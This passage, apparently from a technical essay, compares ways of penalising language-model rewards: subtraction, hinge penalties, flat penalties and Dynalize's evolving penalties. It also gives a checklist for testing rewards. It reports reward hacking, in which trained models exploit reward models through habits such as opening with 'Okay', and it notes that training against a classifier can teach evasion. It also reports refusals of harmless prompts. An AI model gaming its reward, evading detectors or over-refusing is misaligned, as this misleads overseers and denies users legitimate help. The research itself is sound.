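Subtraction did slightly better than the limit on these measures and on the true reward, but slightly worse on two measures of wordiness. Both methods did better than dropping the features, so discouraging a habit worked better than no longer rewarding it.

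The subtracted score here has a lower limit, because a feature's activity can't be negative and all the chosen features raise the reward when active. Once none of them is active, the score can't fall any further, so an answer without hedging gains nothing by becoming still less like a refusal. The result therefore isn't evidence against removing the bonus when the penalty uses logits or other scores that can keep falling.

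*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that changes the penalties during training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for habits that the reward model seems to favor. It can add one penalty at a time. A second model checks every new answer against the current list, and each habit it finds lowers the reward by 0.5 points. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers shows the habit.

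They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for clinical counseling and for creative writing. With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while results on outside tests eventually fell. About 60% of the counseling replies ended up beginning with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, the final counseling score was 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the final writing score was 60.5 instead of 54.8, although the reward-model scores were lower. They also retrained the counseling reward model on about 15,000 pairs of answers that illustrated the bad habits. The model being trained then exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits.

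Each Dynalize penalty is flat, so an answer without a habit gets no credit for being even less like it. But the study compared these penalties only with having none, so graded penalties might have worked as well. Flat penalties also fit some of these habits poorly. The penalty for beginning with "Okay" takes 0.5 points from every reply that does so, although Baldo and colleagues point out that one such reply is harmless and the habit becomes a problem only when most replies begin that way.

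### The case for plain subtraction

Plain subtraction is simple because it has one weight and needs neither a threshold nor the labels to set one. It also works well when λ is small. If S is a probability, the bonus can't exceed λτ, so a refusal can't outscore an acceptable answer that leads it by more than λτ in helpfulness. With λ and τ both at 0.5, a lead of 0.25 is enough.

Sometimes developers always want a further reduction, as with the cost of running a model. A threshold would then discard information they care about.

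Subtracting a penalty also gives a training signal everywhere, which matters when a model rarely produces anything acceptable. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to reproduce a film quotation. When only the exact quotation was rewarded, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that produced it about 0.5% of the time did not. Rewards for getting closer to the target can teach a model things it almost never did before. A linear penalty gives this kind of gradual signal to a model whose answers are all harmful, and so does a hinge penalty, which has the same slope above the threshold. This is therefore an argument against flat penalties, gates and caps, but not against hinges.

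*RLVP* (2026) makes a similar case for penalties on an agent's individual steps. When every attempt at a task fails, the reward for success is the same for all of them, so only the penalties distinguish better attempts from worse ones. It also warns that an agent trained on penalties alone can do best by not acting. It recommends always keeping the reward for finishing the task, and penalizing bad actions but never a lack of progress.

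Developers can also combine the two approaches by using a steep penalty above the threshold and a slight one below it. With slopes of 6 and 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.01 from the good answer's reward and 1.25 from the harmful answer's. Some bonus remains, and group normalization can enlarge it.

### Testing a reward

Developers can find many of these problems before training by scoring a fixed set of answers. The set should cover sensitive but legitimate questions, with several acceptable answers to each.

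1. Score some useless answers, including a stock refusal, a blank reply and a fluent passage on another subject. For an agent, include an attempt that stops immediately. If any of these beats an acceptable answer, training will probably find it.
2. Compare pairs of acceptable answers that people judge equally good but that have different penalty scores. The average difference in reward is the dissimilarity bonus, and developers can compare it with what a real improvement earns.
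3. Recalculate the rewards at many values of λ and note where the ranking changes. This requires no training. The chosen weight should be below the point where a refusal overtakes a good answer (λ = 5 in the three-answer example) for nearly every question. If such a weight is too small to deter harmful answers, the developers need a different design.
4. During training, log how much each component varies within each group, before any normalization. The log shows how often the penalty alone determines the advantages.
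5. Evaluate the trained model with a scorer that took no part in training, and count refusals of harmless prompts separately.

The work on adaptive safe context learning shows why the last step matters. Reinforcement learning reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmless prompts from 15.0% to 4.3% and raised its average safety rate from 97.2% to 99.0%. But Qwen3Guard both supplied the training rewards and judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from answers that suit that classifier. Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it. Baldo and colleagues used outside benchmarks and repeated the counseling evaluation with other judges. With one of them, Kimi K3, the final scores were 4.06 with Dynalize and 3.54 without it.

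To measure the effect of the bonus alone, developers would have to train the same model twice, once with a linear penalty and once with a hinge penalty. They would adjust each penalty's weight until both models gave equally few unacceptable answers, then compare how often each model refused harmless questions and how useful its other answers were.
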